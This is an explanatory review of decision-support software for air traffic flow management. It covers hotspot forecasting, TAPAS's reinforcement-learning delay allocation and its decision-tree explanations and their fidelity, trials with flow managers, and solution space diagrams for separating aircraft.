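A forecast range can also be wrong. If it should contain the true count nine times out of ten, comparing last week's forecasts with last week's traffic will show whether it did. Without that check, flow managers would have to learn from experience how far to trust the range.

Flow managers who act on a poor forecast may have to keep changing the plan. *A Sequential Planning Framework for the Operational Reality of Interacting Air Traffic* (Hoang and Delahaye, 2025) describes flow managers acting hours ahead on imperfect forecasts, and cites EUROCONTROL's observation that rapid updates to flow measures doubled between 2022 and 2023. Poor forecasts may not be the main cause of that increase. But each update can change take-off times that airlines have already planned around, so a flow manager has good reason to wait when the forecast range is wide and the problem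 is still hours away.

### From a sector to its flights

Selecting a bar should list the flights counted in it, with each flight's route, entry time and departure status, so that a flow manager can catch errors in the data. The count is too high if the list includes a cancelled flight, or the same flight twice under an old and a new plan.

The display also has to show how decisions about individual flights affect each sector. The flow managers in Valle and colleagues' trial could inspect the delay of each flight, but they asked to see the effect of a solution by sector instead, along with totals such as the number of flights affected and the delay saved. They plan by sector, while the software made its decisions flight by flight. Even if each delay looked reasonable, they could not have seen from a list of delays whether a neighbouring sector was about to exceed its capacity.

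### Trying a measure before applying it

A what-if function applies a measure to a copy of the traffic and redraws the charts. Valle and colleagues' flow tool had one. In the version used in EUROCONTROL's occupancy trial, a coordinator could simulate a measure and publish the result, and the flow manager then formally approved the measure or asked for changes before it went live.

The copy can go out of date while the flow manager is studying it. Hoang and colleagues give the example of storms over central Europe, where flow managers in Munich, Vienna and Zurich might each protect their own sectors with measures that affect the same flights. Each would be looking at traffic that the others were about to change. The effects of two measures that work well separately may also not be additive, because in the European system a flight subject to both gets the longer of the two delays rather than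 their sum.

A flow manager could notice this if the tool showed when the copy was made, reran the simulation just before the measure went live, and marked any count that had changed. Comparing predicted and actual counts afterwards would reveal problems that emerge more slowly, such as a sector that is always busier than predicted. It also helps to know which sectors the simulation covers, because if it covers only local ones, an all-clear doesn't rule out that the overload has moved elsewhere.

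### When a low count is still hard work

Traffic with the same entry count and occupancy count can give a controller very different amounts of work. Twelve airliners flying in the same direction at the same speed and altitude give a controller little to do, but the work increases greatly if four of them are climbing through the others' levels and two routes cross. *Human machine collaboration in en route operations* attributes this sort of complexity to differences in altitude, speed and route.

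The Maastricht data may show the same thing. The sector with a capacity of about 38 entries an hour occasionally took as many as 62, but in those hours it never held more than 19 flights at once, a number it also reached with 38 entries. Dalichampt and Plusquellec suggest that the sector could take so many because the traffic was smooth or less complex, though they add that confirming this would require examining the flights.

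Researchers have tried for decades to replace aircraft counts with a measure of difficulty. Romani de Oliveira and colleagues describe a NASA metric called dynamic density, which combines the number of aircraft with the conflicts among them and how hard those conflicts are to solve. Capacity then becomes the highest acceptable complexity instead of a number of flights. But the calculation needs many inputs that control centres do not usually have.

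Unlike an ordinary hotspot, a complexity hotspot is a group of aircraft that will be difficult to handle together. It can therefore occupy one corner of a sector, move with the traffic and arise when the sector is well below capacity. Turning or slowing a single aircraft might be enough to resolve it, while adding a sector may not help if the new boundary runs through the middle of the group.

### The ASTRA project

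ASTRA, a European research project, built a tool for flow management positions (FMPs) to predict hotspots up to an hour ahead. Advanced conventional tools predict them about 20 minutes ahead, according to *AI-Enabled Tactical FMP Hotspot Prediction and Resolution (ASTRA)* (Groia, Vendruscolo and colleagues, 2025). The extra time would let a flow manager act before the traffic reaches the controller.

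*AI-enabled tactical FMP hotspot prediction and resolution*, a summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research portal, describes software that predicts each aircraft's path from its last known position and its flight plan. For each moment in the coming hour, the software groups the aircraft into clusters and matches them with the clusters from its previous calculation, so that the display can follow one problem over time. It scores complexity on several measures, converts each score to a percentage and combines them with a statistical model. It then proposes changes of route, altitude or speed for particular aircraft, which the flow manager can simulate before choosing one.

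De Bortoli, Koopman and colleagues (2026) explain in *A machine learning framework for predicting and resolving complex tactical air traffic* that the percentage scores are relative to each sector's own history. A score of 80% in a quiet sector may therefore mean less work than 60% in a busy one, and a flow manager who compared the two directly could protect the wrong sector. Nobody can verify a score by going through a list of flights, as they could with a count. Groia and colleagues planned to break the score down into contributing factors and show a map of the traffic with and without each proposed action, which should make an odd score easier to question.

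The project developed the concept with three groups of experts:

- Eleven people attended a workshop on user needs, seven of them members of the project itself.
- Five operational staff, including two flow managers and two control room supervisors, discussed the display in Geneva, with individual interviews of an hour and a half.
- The four members of an outside advisory board reviewed the concept and the requirements. Two came from policy or regulatory bodies, one from an air traffic service provider, and one was an expert in both control and flow management.

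The board endorsed the concept. Its members expected it to reduce controllers' workload and improve their situation awareness by removing difficult traffic early. They also warned of a "domino effect", in which resolving one complex area creates another, and one member doubted that the software could explain its proposals clearly. Flow managers said the tool would change their job and require more coordination with controllers.

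However, the board was judging descriptions and predicting other people's situation awareness. Groia and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise did not measure performance and that so few opinions cannot be generalised.

Flow managers, controllers and supervisors later tested the tool in simulations. Gauci, Koopman and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time validation of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity prediction*, report that its recommendations reduced controllers' workload, increased capacity and, in most cases, saved fuel. Participants liked the display but wanted better integration with their existing tools and more realistic scenarios. These results are an advance on the workshops, but good recommendations can lower controllers' workload even if the flow manager accepts them without understanding what made the traffic difficult.

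## Explaining how automation resolved a hotspot

When software clears a hotspot, a demand chart shows that the count has fallen and a list shows which flights will leave late, but neither shows why the software chose those flights. TAPAS, the European project behind the trials by Valle and colleagues, built a prototype to explain these choices to flow managers. Kravaris, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Explaining deep reinforcement learning decisions in complex multiagent settings*. A neural network sets the delays, a simpler model imitates the network to explain the delays, and a visual analytics tool displays the results of both.

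### How the software sets the delays

The prototype plans a whole day of Spanish traffic in advance, about 6,600 to 6,800 flights on the most demanding test days. Each flight is an agent, software that observes its situation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. A simulation steps through the day ten minutes at a time. At each step, every flight still on the ground adds between 0 and 10 minutes to its delay, up to a set maximum. The simulation then recounts the traffic in every sector, since many flights may have moved at once. A long delay therefore builds up from many small decisions, as with one Iberia flight in the test data that reached 100 minutes through 23 additions.

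For each of the eleven options, a neural network called a deep Q-network estimates the flight's total future reward, and the flight normally takes the option with the highest estimate. The inputs are the flight's delay so far, its take-off time, the sectors it crosses, the minutes it spends in each, and the number, place and time of the hotspots it is in. All the flights share one network, so two flights with the same inputs would get the same estimates.

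The network learned these estimates from a fixed rule for the reward:

- A flight in no hotspot receives C − (its delay ÷ the maximum delay).
- A flight in a hotspot receives −P × (its minutes in hotspots ÷ the length of the day's longest flight).

C and P are positive constants. The delay term cannot exceed 1, so if C is greater than 1, a flight scores better with the longest permitted delay outside a hotspot than with no delay inside one. That should make the software good at emptying hotspots, but also prone to imposing long delays when an overload is severe.

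Kravaris and colleagues tested the network on some of the busiest days of summer 2019. Using delays alone, it cut hotspots from 92 to about 5 on 14 July and from 79 to about 5 on 8 July. On 5 July it left about 38 of 100, although it delayed more than 1,500 flights by an average of 56 minutes each. Another version first caps the altitude of some flights and then sets delays. On 14 July, this reduced the average delay per flight from 10.7 minutes to 8.1.

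### One flight, from hotspot to reason

In the Madrid sector from the previous section, more than 44 entries in an hour count as a hotspot, and 49 flights are due in the hour from 09:20. An invented flight from Seville to Paris is scheduled to take off at 09:30 and enter the sector at 10:05.

At the 08:00 step, the flight has no delay and is in one hotspot. The network's highest estimate is for adding 10 minutes of delay, which moves the flight's entry to 10:15. Other flights have moved too, but 46 remain in the overloaded hour, including this one. At 08:10, the highest estimate is for adding 5 more minutes. This moves the entry to 10:20, just after the overloaded hour ends, and the flight gets no more delay at later steps.

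The network computes its estimates through several layers of 512 units each, and nobody can read the reason for an estimate from the weights. Kravaris and colleagues therefore trained a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one. They ran the network through 400 simulated days, recorded the situations and the estimates, and used these to train one decision tree for each of the eleven options. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the inputs, such as whether the existing delay is below a threshold, and the results lead along branches to a predicted number. These were stochastic gradient trees, which grow as examples arrive and split a branch only when a statistical test shows enough evidence that the split will reduce the error.

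To explain the 10 minutes added at 08:00, the software takes the tree for "add 10 minutes" and follows the path that fits this flight. Each question on the path becomes an argument for the decision. The path through the tree for another option, such as "add nothing", supplies the counterarguments. A shortened version of what a flow manager would see might look like this:

| Step | Delay added | Hotspots | Hour of hotspot | Existing delay | Time in sector |
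|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 10 min | 1 | from 09:20 | 0 min | 12 min |
| 08:10 | 5 min | 1 | from 09:20 | 10 min | 12 min |

The prototype also draws the range of values each question allows, with the flight's actual value inside it. Placing the steps one below another lets a user check whether the software consistently adds similar delays in similar conditions.

The table describes the flight accurately but omits the two facts a flow manager would most want. The first is that 49 flights were due in the sector against a threshold of 44, which is missing because the sector's count is not among the network's inputs. The second is that 15 minutes is exactly enough to move the flight past 10:20. The flow manager has to open the traffic display to find both.

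That display has two levels. The upper one, Solution Explorer, is a grid with a column for each sector and a row for each hour. A bar in each cell shows the number of entries, with darker shades of grey for longer delays, and a red line marks the capacity wherever demand exceeds it by more than 10%. Users compare solutions side by side at this level. The lower level, Sector Explorer, shows individual flights along a time axis. The chosen sector is in the middle, with the sectors that feed it above and the sectors it feeds below. Selecting a flight shows its delays step by step, with the arguments for each.

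### Arguments that are hard to use

The published examples are harder to interpret than the invented one. For a flight that received no extra delay at one step, the first two arguments are that it is in two hotspots, both in the same sector. A flow manager would expect a hotspot to be a reason to delay the flight. Perhaps the network had learned that other flights would clear these hotspots, or that a short delay would not get this flight out of them, but the flow manager cannot tell which from the arguments.

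The list also includes an existing delay of no more than 3.12 minutes and, further down, one of no more than 1.56 minutes. Neither number seems to have any operational meaning. Kravaris and colleagues divided each input into 64 equal intervals before training, and the thresholds look like the edges of the first two.

For a second flight, which received one extra minute of delay, the software listed arguments for adding that minute and for adding none. Both lists include the flight's existing one-minute delay and the period of its third hotspot. Kravaris and colleagues handle this overlap by looking at the differences between the lists. This helps, but a path through a tree only shows how the tree reached one estimate. An option is chosen because its estimate is higher than another's, and the lists include neither number.

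The length of the explanations is another problem. The deepest paths had 24 to 28 questions in trees trained on a single day, and 31 to 35 after training on three more days. A complete explanation for a flight with 23 additions could include several hundred conditions, many of them repeated from one step to the next.

### Fidelity

An explanation from a surrogate describes the surrogate. It describes the network only as far as the two match, and researchers measure this with fidelity, the share of decisions on which both pick the same option. Kravaris and colleagues published these figures for trees trained on one day each:

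| Day in 2019 | Delays only | Delays and altitude caps |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June | 96.6% | 94.5% |
| 3 July | 94.1% | 97.6% |
| 4 July | 90.0% | 92.7% |
| 5 July | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 8 July | 94.7% | 92.4% |
| 17 July | 89.5% | 94.2% |

Trees trained on the first four days did about as well on the last two, with 94.2% and 92.1% for delays only. The method therefore does more than memorise a particular day.

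These are good scores for a surrogate, but they still allow many mismatches in a day. If each of 6,700 flights involved ten decisions, the tree's output would differ from the network's on about 2,300 of the 67,000 decisions at the highest fidelity for delays only, and on about 7,000 at the lowest. For a flight with 23 additions, the chance that the two match every time is about 45% at the highest fidelity and 8% at the lowest, assuming that mismatches are independent. They more likely cluster in certain kinds of situation, so the explanations would be sound throughout for some flights and poor for others.

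When the surrogate and the network disagree, the prototype still shows arguments, because it always follows the tree for the option the network chose. The flow manager then reads reasons for a delay that the surrogate would not have picked. The software has both choices, so a display could mark these cases, and a flow manager could treat the reasons with more suspicion. In the tests, up to 4% of choices followed a partly random exploration rule instead of the highest estimate, so explaining the estimates cannot give the real reason for those choices.

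An overall percentage can also make a surrogate look better than it is. On 5 July, only 23% of the flights had a delay of five minutes or more, and even heavily delayed flights added nothing at some steps, so "add nothing" was probably by far the most common decision. If it made up 90% of all decisions, a tree that always predicted "add nothing" would reach 90% fidelity while getting every delay wrong. Kravaris and colleagues give one figure per day for each type of solution, which does not rule this out. Separate figures for decisions that added a delay would be more informative, since those are the decisions a flow manager is likely to question.

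Fidelity also counts every mismatch equally. The reasons are probably still good enough if the network adds 4 minutes and the tree would have added 5, but they are not if the network adds 10 and the tree would have added nothing. The tree can also agree with the network on a decision but not on how strongly to prefer it. As the trees learned from more days, their average error in estimating the reward rose from about 1.0 to 2.7, while fidelity stayed high. A display that used the trees to show how much better one option was than another could therefore mislead even when it ranked the right option first.

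Two trees can also match the network equally well while splitting on different inputs, because some inputs carry much of the same information. A flight's take-off time, for example, largely determines when it reaches a hotspot. *CDT* (2020), a paper on explaining reinforcement learning with decision trees, therefore argues that fidelity is not enough and that researchers should also measure stability, by training the surrogate several times and comparing the results. If the explanation for a delay changed with each training run, a flow manager would have little reason to rely on it.

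*Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (2018) adds another measure, play performance, which is how well the surrogate does when it makes the decisions itself. A surrogate with 95% fidelity could still perform worse than the original model, because the 5% of decisions on which they differ might include those for the few flights whose delays clear a hotspot.

One way to remove the gap between the two models is to let the simple one make the decisions. *XDQN* (2023) describes a method that trains an interpretable model alongside the deep network and then uses only the interpretable one. It performed about as well as an ordinary deep Q-network on large, realistic problems with many agents. Because the explanation comes from the model that made the decision, it accurately reflects how the decision was made. However, a decision path with 30 questions is still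 hard to read.

### Why one flight's reasons may not explain the solution

An accurate account of one flight's delay can still puzzle a flow manager. Suppose the Madrid sector feeds a northern sector that also has a threshold of 44, with 43 entries due in the hour from 10:40. To clear the Madrid hotspot, the software delays five flights, and three of them now reach the northern sector in that hour. This brings the northern sector to 46 entries, so the software delays two other flights, which never go near Madrid.

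In the tree, the reason for each of those two delays is that the flight was in a hotspot in the northern sector. That was true when the software added the delay, but a flow manager who checks the original chart finds 43 entries and no hotspot, and may conclude that the delays are a mistake. Cancelling them would bring the northern sector back to 46 entries, while cancelling the Madrid delays instead would leave the two flights delayed unnecessarily. The two delays were needed because of the other five, but no tree can show this because each agent's inputs cover only its own flight and the hotspots it is in.

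It is equally hard to explain why the software delayed one flight and not another. In the Madrid hotspot, 17 flights were due between 10:00 and 10:20, and the software needed to move only a few of them. The description "in one hotspot, in the hour from 09:20" applies to all 17, so it can't explain why the Seville flight had to wait while another left on time. That depends on small differences in the two flights' situations and on what the remaining flights did at the same step.

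When every delay in a joint solution is necessary, the solution can be explained by removing one delay, rerunning the simulation and showing what goes wrong. But if the software delays six flights when five would be enough, removing any one delay leaves 44 entries and no hotspot, so each delay looks unnecessary, even though removing two brings the hotspot back. The test therefore has to cover groups of flights as well as single ones, and 1,500 delayed flights form far too many groups to test them all. A flow manager could choose the group, such as all the delayed flights from one airport, and see which sectors overload without those delays.

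The reasons for delays also don't explain why some hotspots remain. On 5 July about 38 remained, and a flow manager would have had to decide whether to open extra sectors. The manager would benefit from knowing why the software couldn't clear them, for example because flights were already at their maximum delay or there was no spare capacity nearby.

### The trial with Spanish flow managers

The TAPAS team tested the prototype over three days at CRIDA, the Spanish research centre that coordinated the project. Flow managers worked with two screens. One showed the kind of demand charts they use at work, connected to a simulation of the European network, and the other showed the visual analytics tool. They spent the first day or two learning the tools (the two published accounts differ on how long) and completed eight exercises based on traffic from busy days in July 2019.

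The manual, collaborative and automatic runs matched levels 1, 2 and 3 of the Master Plan. The automatic runs are the most relevant here because the flow managers had to work out from the displays alone what the software had done and why.

Valle and colleagues report that the flow managers found the tool helpful for awareness but too detailed, and sometimes found it unclear how to access the explanations. The managers' request to see effects by sector makes sense given the northern-sector example, because a sector view would show the flights arriving from Madrid, which a list of one flight's arguments would omit.

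The flow managers said they never needed the detail in operation, and Kravaris and colleagues did see them consult it much less after training. But when a solution was complex and covered all of Spain, they tended to go back to the details to find out why something had happened. In one case, a flight that was in no hotspot at the start was delayed because measures for other flights had created a new one. So the detail seems useful during operations, though only when a result is surprising. A tool could hide it by default and offer it wherever a delayed flight was in no hotspot on the original chart.

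The two accounts also disagree about how much choice the flow managers had in the collaborative runs. Valle and colleagues report that the managers had to implement the whole solution or none of it. Kravaris and colleagues write that the managers could select a part, but that partial solutions did not always work. The difference may be small in practice, because someone who can remove a measure but cannot tell which other measures depend on it has little choice except to accept or reject everything. The flow managers asked for a way to apply some of the measures, look at the new situation and request further solutions for what remained. This would suit their normal practice of working on one problem at a time and let them follow the reasoning as they went, but it might lose some of the benefit of solving everything together.

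The flow managers did not reject the new approach, but they also wanted a guarantee that the software would not favour one airline or country over another. The reward rule contains no term for airline or country, but this does not ensure equal treatment, because airlines differ in their routes and departure times, which are among the network's inputs. The arguments for a single delay cannot establish whether the software favours an airline, but comparing each airline's total delay with its share of the traffic at least shows where to look.

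The automatic solutions worked well for small and medium overloads, but they created very high delays for large or long-lasting ones, as expected from the reward rule. Flow managers would normally deal with such an overload by changing the sectors, an option the software did not have. An explanation that only compares a delay of 10 minutes with a delay of 5 would therefore leave out the flow manager's best alternative.

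The evidence on understanding is thin. It comes from questionnaires, observation and debriefings, which Kravaris and colleagues analysed only qualitatively because of the number of people involved. Neither account gives an objective score for situation awareness, such as how many delays a flow manager could explain correctly after an automatic run. The exercises also compared levels of automation rather than the same automation with and without explanations, so they cannot show how much the trees contributed beyond the demand charts. These limits are normal for such an early project. CORDIS records that TAPAS fully reached level 1 and partly reached level 2 of the nine technology readiness levels.

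SESAR JU, the European partnership that funded TAPAS, was more positive and announced that the results helped confirm explainability as "a key element to develop trust in AI solutions". Valle and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that users need to trust the system rather than to have explanations, and that seeing the effect of a solution before deciding did more for trust than the explanations. Neither conclusion is based on a comparison of groups with different displays, but the second is closer to what the flow managers said.

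### The algorithm they already trusted

The flow managers cited CASA (Computer Assisted Slot Allocation) to support their view that level 3 automation needs few explanations. This EUROCONTROL system allocates the delays when a flow manager limits the number of flights entering a sector. Valle and colleagues describe it as a black box to the people who rely on it every day. These users trust it because it solves their imbalances.

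This is a fair challenge to the idea behind the prototype. If years of good results are enough, designers might do better to improve the solutions than the explanations. But the two systems are not quite comparable. CASA applies a limit that the flow manager has chosen, for a sector and period the flow manager knows, and delays flights roughly in the order in which they would arrive. Users may never see its calculations, but they know its purpose and can state its rule in a sentence. The TAPAS network chooses the hotspots, flights and delays all at once, across the whole country, and its rule is spread over thousands of weights.

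CASA has also been in use long enough for people to learn how it behaves. The TAPAS network may be harder to learn, because it needs retraining to perform well on new days. A network trained on five earlier days left about 24 of the 92 hotspots on 14 July unresolved. Further training on that day's traffic reduced this to 5, but with 25% more delay than a network trained for that day from the start. A flow manager who had learned in June which solutions the network tends to choose might find that these had changed in July.

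Trust in CASA does not show that its results are good for the whole network. The TAPAS team counted the hotspots in Spanish airspace on three days in 2019 after the usual delays had taken effect. On one day there were almost as many as before, and on the other two there were more. This does not prove that CASA failed, because the usual process leaves some hotspots to be resolved on the day itself. But it suggests that flow managers judge the algorithm by its effect on the sector they asked it to protect, and can miss its effects elsewhere.

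CASA was also missing from the manual runs in the trial, so the flow managers had to calculate the delays by hand. They found this very difficult even for Madrid alone. Nobody normally works this way, so any advantage of the prototype over those runs comes partly from the unrealistic comparison.

### Later work on explaining flow measures

According to SESAR JU, flow managers and supervisors made a similar demand of ASTRA, the project that predicts difficult clusters of traffic an hour ahead. One of their first requests was that the tool explain why it proposes a solution and how effective the solution would be. ASTRA's designers put most of their effort into effectiveness, by showing how each proposal would change the complexity score. For a change of altitude, according to *AI-Enabled Tactical FMP Hotspot Prediction and Resolution (ASTRA)*, the display might also show which other aircraft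 occupy the new level, and when. These are facts about the traffic that a flow manager can check, and they need no surrogate. ASTRA's problem is also easier than TAPAS's, because it deals with one cluster of aircraft at a time rather than a day of traffic.

CORDIS reports that the software ranks its proposed actions by probability and describes this as an aid to interpretation. In this kind of learning system, the probability of an action usually expresses how strongly the software prefers it. A flow manager who sees 80% next to a proposal could easily mistake it for the chance that the proposal will work. The two could differ widely, particularly in traffic unlike the training data. A label such as "preferred option", with the predicted complexity next to it, would avoid the confusion.

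Flow managers reviewed mock-ups of the display in October 2024. Gauci and colleagues later reported benefits in simulations, but those results do not establish whether the explanations worked.

Beiser (2025), in *Tackling the Air Traffic Flow and Capacity Management Problem*, uses a different kind of software, answer set programming. Programmers write the rules of the problem as logical statements, and a solver searches for plans that satisfy them. In principle, the software can then trace a delay back to the rules that required it, such as a sector's capacity, without needing a second model to estimate the reasons. Joint solutions are still difficult to explain, because a chain of rules that runs through hundreds of flights may be correct but too long to read. Beiser was still presenting this as ongoing research in March 2026, at a workshop with the control room supplier Frequentis (CAIML,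 *Workshop at industry partner Frequentis*).

Language models could condense such accounts into a few sentences. *CHATATC* (Abdulhak, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an early prototype, built from more than 80,000 records of ground delay programmes in the United States, that answers questions about past measures. The prototype could correctly give a programme's rate, duration and recorded reason, but had trouble with questions about extremes, such as which programme was the longest. The team tested it with their own questions, drawing on the experience of a co-author who manages traffic for the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than in a trial with operators on shift.

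The reasons CHATATC retrieves are also simpler. When a person started a delay programme because of "wind at Newark", somebody recorded that reason at the time. There is no such record of why a neural network delayed the Seville flight by 15 minutes. To explain that delay, a language model would have to use the tree's arguments or the traffic data, and it could produce a fluent sentence that matches neither. Developers would have to check its sentences against the network's decisions, as they do with the tree, although a sentence is harder to score than a number of minutes.

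## Displaying the range of safe options in a conflict

Decision trees and language models explain a choice that software has already made. A controller with four minutes to separate two aircraft may care less about how the software chose a turn than about whether the turn will work and what other manoeuvres would. A display can help with both by showing which manoeuvres would keep the aircraft apart and which would not, without describing the software.

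### Starting from the traffic

Such displays come from ecological interface design, a method that Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out around 1990, originally for process plants. The designer first works out what the operator's working environment, the "ecology", allows. To do this, the designer uses Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy, which describes a system at several levels, from its purposes at the top to its physical parts at the bottom. Each level provides the means of achieving the one above. The designer then draws the limits of that environment on the screen so that the operator can see and act on them directly.

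Van Dam, Mulder and van Paassen (2008), in *Ecological Interface Design of a Tactical Airborne Separation Assistance Tool*, applied the method to pilots who would keep their own aircraft clear of others. The top level of their hierarchy is safe, productive and efficient travel. The next level is what a flight must do to achieve this, such as staying 5 miles from other aircraft and getting closer to its destination, followed by the ways an aircraft can move, and finally the aircraft and the airspace. An ordinary traffic display shows the bottom level well, but pilots have to work out in their heads how a particular turn will affect separation. The designers wanted to show that effect on the screen.

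They had two reasons for not giving the pilot a solution. First, being given a solution discourages people from looking for a better one. Second, the traffic will sooner or later produce a situation that the software's designers did not foresee, and people improvise better than software in such situations. The second reason was probably stronger in 2008 than it is now, though pilots and controllers still have knowledge that the software lacks.

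In *Designing for Situation Awareness*, Mulder, Borst and van Paassen observe that much research examines what operators are aware of, but only a few studies examine what they should be aware of. An ecological display is one answer to the second question. Suppose software recommends a right turn of 15 degrees. An explanation of the algorithm might list the manoeuvres it compared and how it scored each one. An ecological display would show that any heading within about 10 degrees of the present one leads to a conflict, so a 15-degree turn is enough, with some margin. The controller could also use the display to judge a turn that a colleague or pilot had suggested, because it shows the traffic rather than the algorithm's reasoning.

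### From two aircraft to a forbidden zone

Suppose aircraft A and B are at the same altitude and must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart. A is flying north. B is 40 miles east and 40 miles north of A, flying west. Both fly at 480 knots, or 8 miles a minute, so if neither changes course they will meet in five minutes, 40 miles north of where A is now.

Marking the meeting point on a map would not tell the controller how to avoid it. As Van Dam and colleagues explain, the closest point of approach moves as soon as an aircraft turns, so an aircraft can turn away from the marked spot and still come too close to the other. The problem becomes simpler if we look only at how B moves relative to A. Each pair of numbers below gives an eastward and a northward component:

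- B's position relative to A is p = (40, 40) miles.
- A's velocity is (0, 8) and B's is (−8, 0) miles a minute, so B's velocity relative to A is v = (−8, −8).
- The time to closest approach is −(p₁v₁ + p₂v₂) ÷ |v|², where |v| is the relative speed. Here it is 640 ÷ 128, or 5 minutes.
- The miss distance is |p₁v₂ − p₂v₁| ÷ |v|, which here is 0.

If A turns right by 10 degrees, its velocity becomes (1.39, 7.88), and B's velocity relative to A becomes (−9.39, −7.88). The miss distance is then 60.4 ÷ 12.26, or 4.9 miles, just short of the minimum. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table, which ignores the time an aircraft takes to turn:

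| A's turn | Miss distance | Time to closest approach | A's distance by then from where it would have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left 15° | 7.4 miles | 5.8 min | 12.0 miles |
| Left 10° | 4.9 miles | 5.5 min | 7.6 miles |
| None | 0 miles | 5.0 min | 0 miles |
| Right 10° | 4.9 miles | 4.6 min | 6.4 miles |
| Right 15° | 7.4 miles | 4.4 min | 9.2 miles |

Because the two aircraft fly at the same speed, turning A changes the direction of its path relative to B by only half the angle of the turn. The aircraft are now 56.6 miles apart, so the miss distance is 56.6 × sin(half the turn) miles. It reaches 5 miles when A turns 10.1 degrees either way, so the forbidden headings run from about 350° to 010°.

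Van Dam and colleagues considered a compass scale with that range coloured red. That alone would be useful, but it has two faults. The red band moves when the speed changes, and at 440 knots it would run from about 343° to 006°. The band also doesn't show how long a solution will take. In the example, its two edges are equally close to A's heading, but a right turn, which takes A behind B, adds fewer miles than a left turn, which takes A across in front of B.

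Plotting heading and speed together solves both problems. Two lines from A that just touch the sides of a 5-mile circle around B form a wedge. If A's velocity relative to B points inside this wedge, A and B will come too close. In the example, the lines lie 5.1 degrees either side of north-east. But the controller chooses A's actual velocity, so the designer adds B's velocity to every point in the wedge, which shifts the wedge 480 knots to the west.

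The result is a solution space diagram. An arrow from the centre shows A's heading by its direction and A's speed by its length. Two circles mark the slowest and fastest speeds A can fly, and the wedge between the two lines is red. A's arrow now ends inside the wedge, and the controller can solve the conflict by moving its tip to any point outside the wedge and between the circles. For example, A could turn right 7 degrees and slow to 440 knots, though neither change would be enough alone. Without a turn, A would have to slow to about 400 knots or speed up to about 575, so controllers generally prefer turns.

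### Reading the diagram

The tip of the wedge lies at the end of B's velocity arrow, and the wedge opens towards B's position, so a user can tell which aircraft caused the wedge. The distance from the end of A's arrow to the tip shows A's speed relative to B. This is about 760 knots after a 15-degree right turn and about 580 after a 15-degree left turn, which is why the left turn takes longer to resolve the conflict. From this, Van Dam and colleagues derive the rule that a change should be small but should keep A's arrow away from the tip, where the two aircraft would fly almost parallel and the conflict would take a long time to resolve.

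The wedge widens as the aircraft approach each other. With two and a half minutes left, the forbidden headings in the example extend 20 degrees on either side of north, and with one minute left, 52 degrees. This growth conveys some urgency, but Van Dam and colleagues note that it becomes pronounced only in the last minute, when the aircraft's own collision avoidance system should already be handling the conflict.

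The diagram is more valuable when there is a third aircraft. Suppose C is 8 miles east and 60 miles north of A, flying south at 480 knots. It will pass 8 miles from A and at least 8 miles from B, so it isn't in conflict with either. But C adds a second wedge to the diagram, covering headings from about 006° to 025°. The 15-degree right turn that looked best with only B present would now take A within 0.1 miles of C. A left turn of 11 degrees or more would clear both. A controller using a radar screen would have to work this out from the positions and speeds of three aircraft, whereas the diagram shows that the right turn would put A's heading inside a red wedge.

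The diagram takes some learning, because its red areas represent combinations of heading and speed, not places. Van Dam and colleagues drew it on top of the pilot's map and acknowledged that people might confuse the two, for instance by mistaking a wedge for a region of airspace to avoid. They thought seeing each wedge alongside the aircraft that caused it was worth the risk.

Controllers of real traffic now use a display related to the diagram. EUROCONTROL's centre at Maastricht, which handles up to 5,500 flights a day, introduced the display, called LORD, in March 2024. According to TU Delft (2024), whose researchers laid the foundations for LORD, the centre's previous software could identify possible conflicts, but controllers had to find the solutions themselves. LORD's adoption suggests that controllers can work with red zones on a busy screen, but it does not measure how well they understand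 the traffic.

### Do people accept more advice when they can see more?

Software can also propose a point on the diagram, so the controller sees at once whether the advice avoids the red areas. The European project MAHALO later used the diagram in its trials. Three small experiments gave little support to what researchers at Delft and elsewhere had expected, that people would accept an advisory more readily if they saw more of the basis for it.

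In *Effects of transparency on the acceptance of automated resolution advisories*, Goritzlehner, Borst and colleagues (2014) had twelve aerospace students resolve conflicts with automated advice. Showing more of the automation's workings made no significant difference overall to how much advice the students accepted, but its effect depended significantly on the geometry of the conflict, meaning the angle and positions from which the aircraft approached each other. This is plausible, since some conflicts are obvious from the radar screen and others are not. The experiment was exploratory, and the researchers proposed repeating it with more people and with professional controllers.

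Conformance, or how closely an advisory matches what the operator would have done, could matter more than transparency. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016) describes an experiment that varied both. Nine controller trainees each took part in two real-time simulations. They accepted advice more often when it matched their own way of solving conflicts. The difference was about as large as in earlier studies but not significant, probably because there were so few trainees rather than because there was no effect. The trainees also perceived and used the two displays differently.

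In 2019, Delft researchers compared two ways of revealing the automation's reasoning, dividing 16 participants between them. One display stated the variables that the automation used, and the other let participants infer them from the screen. Both included a preview for comparing the automation's solution with the participant's own, but neither group made full use of it. The researchers found no significant difference in acceptance, workload or frustration. The group with the explicit display received more short-term collision alerts, and its automation was active for longer. The extra information may have distracted participants from the traffic, but because each group had different people, those with the explicit display may instead have been less skilled.

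If the groups were equal in size, each had eight people. An experiment that small is likely to detect only a very large difference, around one and a half standard deviations. So these results show only that neither display has an overwhelming advantage in acceptance, not that the two are equally good.

Acceptance of advisories is also a questionable measure of how well an ecological display works. A controller who can see all the safe headings may reject a safe advisory because another heading fits better with the plan for the next aircraft. The designers wanted controllers to have that freedom, so a display could lower acceptance and still work as intended.

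### Novices at the edge of the safe area

In *Solution Space Concept for Trajectory-Based Air Traffic Control*, Klomp (2023) reports three experiments in which participants with varying expertise made every decision themselves, without advisories. The displays included the travel space representation, which is related to the solution space diagram. This representation shows on the map where a controller could place a new waypoint so that an aircraft avoids the others and still returns to its route in time.

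Both novices and experts could control the traffic safely, but novices often relied on the display to choose a solution and frequently picked one close to the limit of what was safe. Experts usually had a plan already and used the display to check it. They also left larger safety margins and trusted the display less.

Klomp then repeated the experiment with a display that showed larger separation buffers and the areas that would lead to inefficient routes. The novices' solutions became as robust as those of the experts in the first experiment. Other differences between the two experiments could have contributed, but the explanation is convincing. The experts already knew to avoid tight solutions, and probably distrusted the first display because it marked them as safe. In the example with only A and B, a right turn of 11 degrees is outside the red area and gives a predicted miss distance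 of 5.4 miles, but an expert would probably want more.

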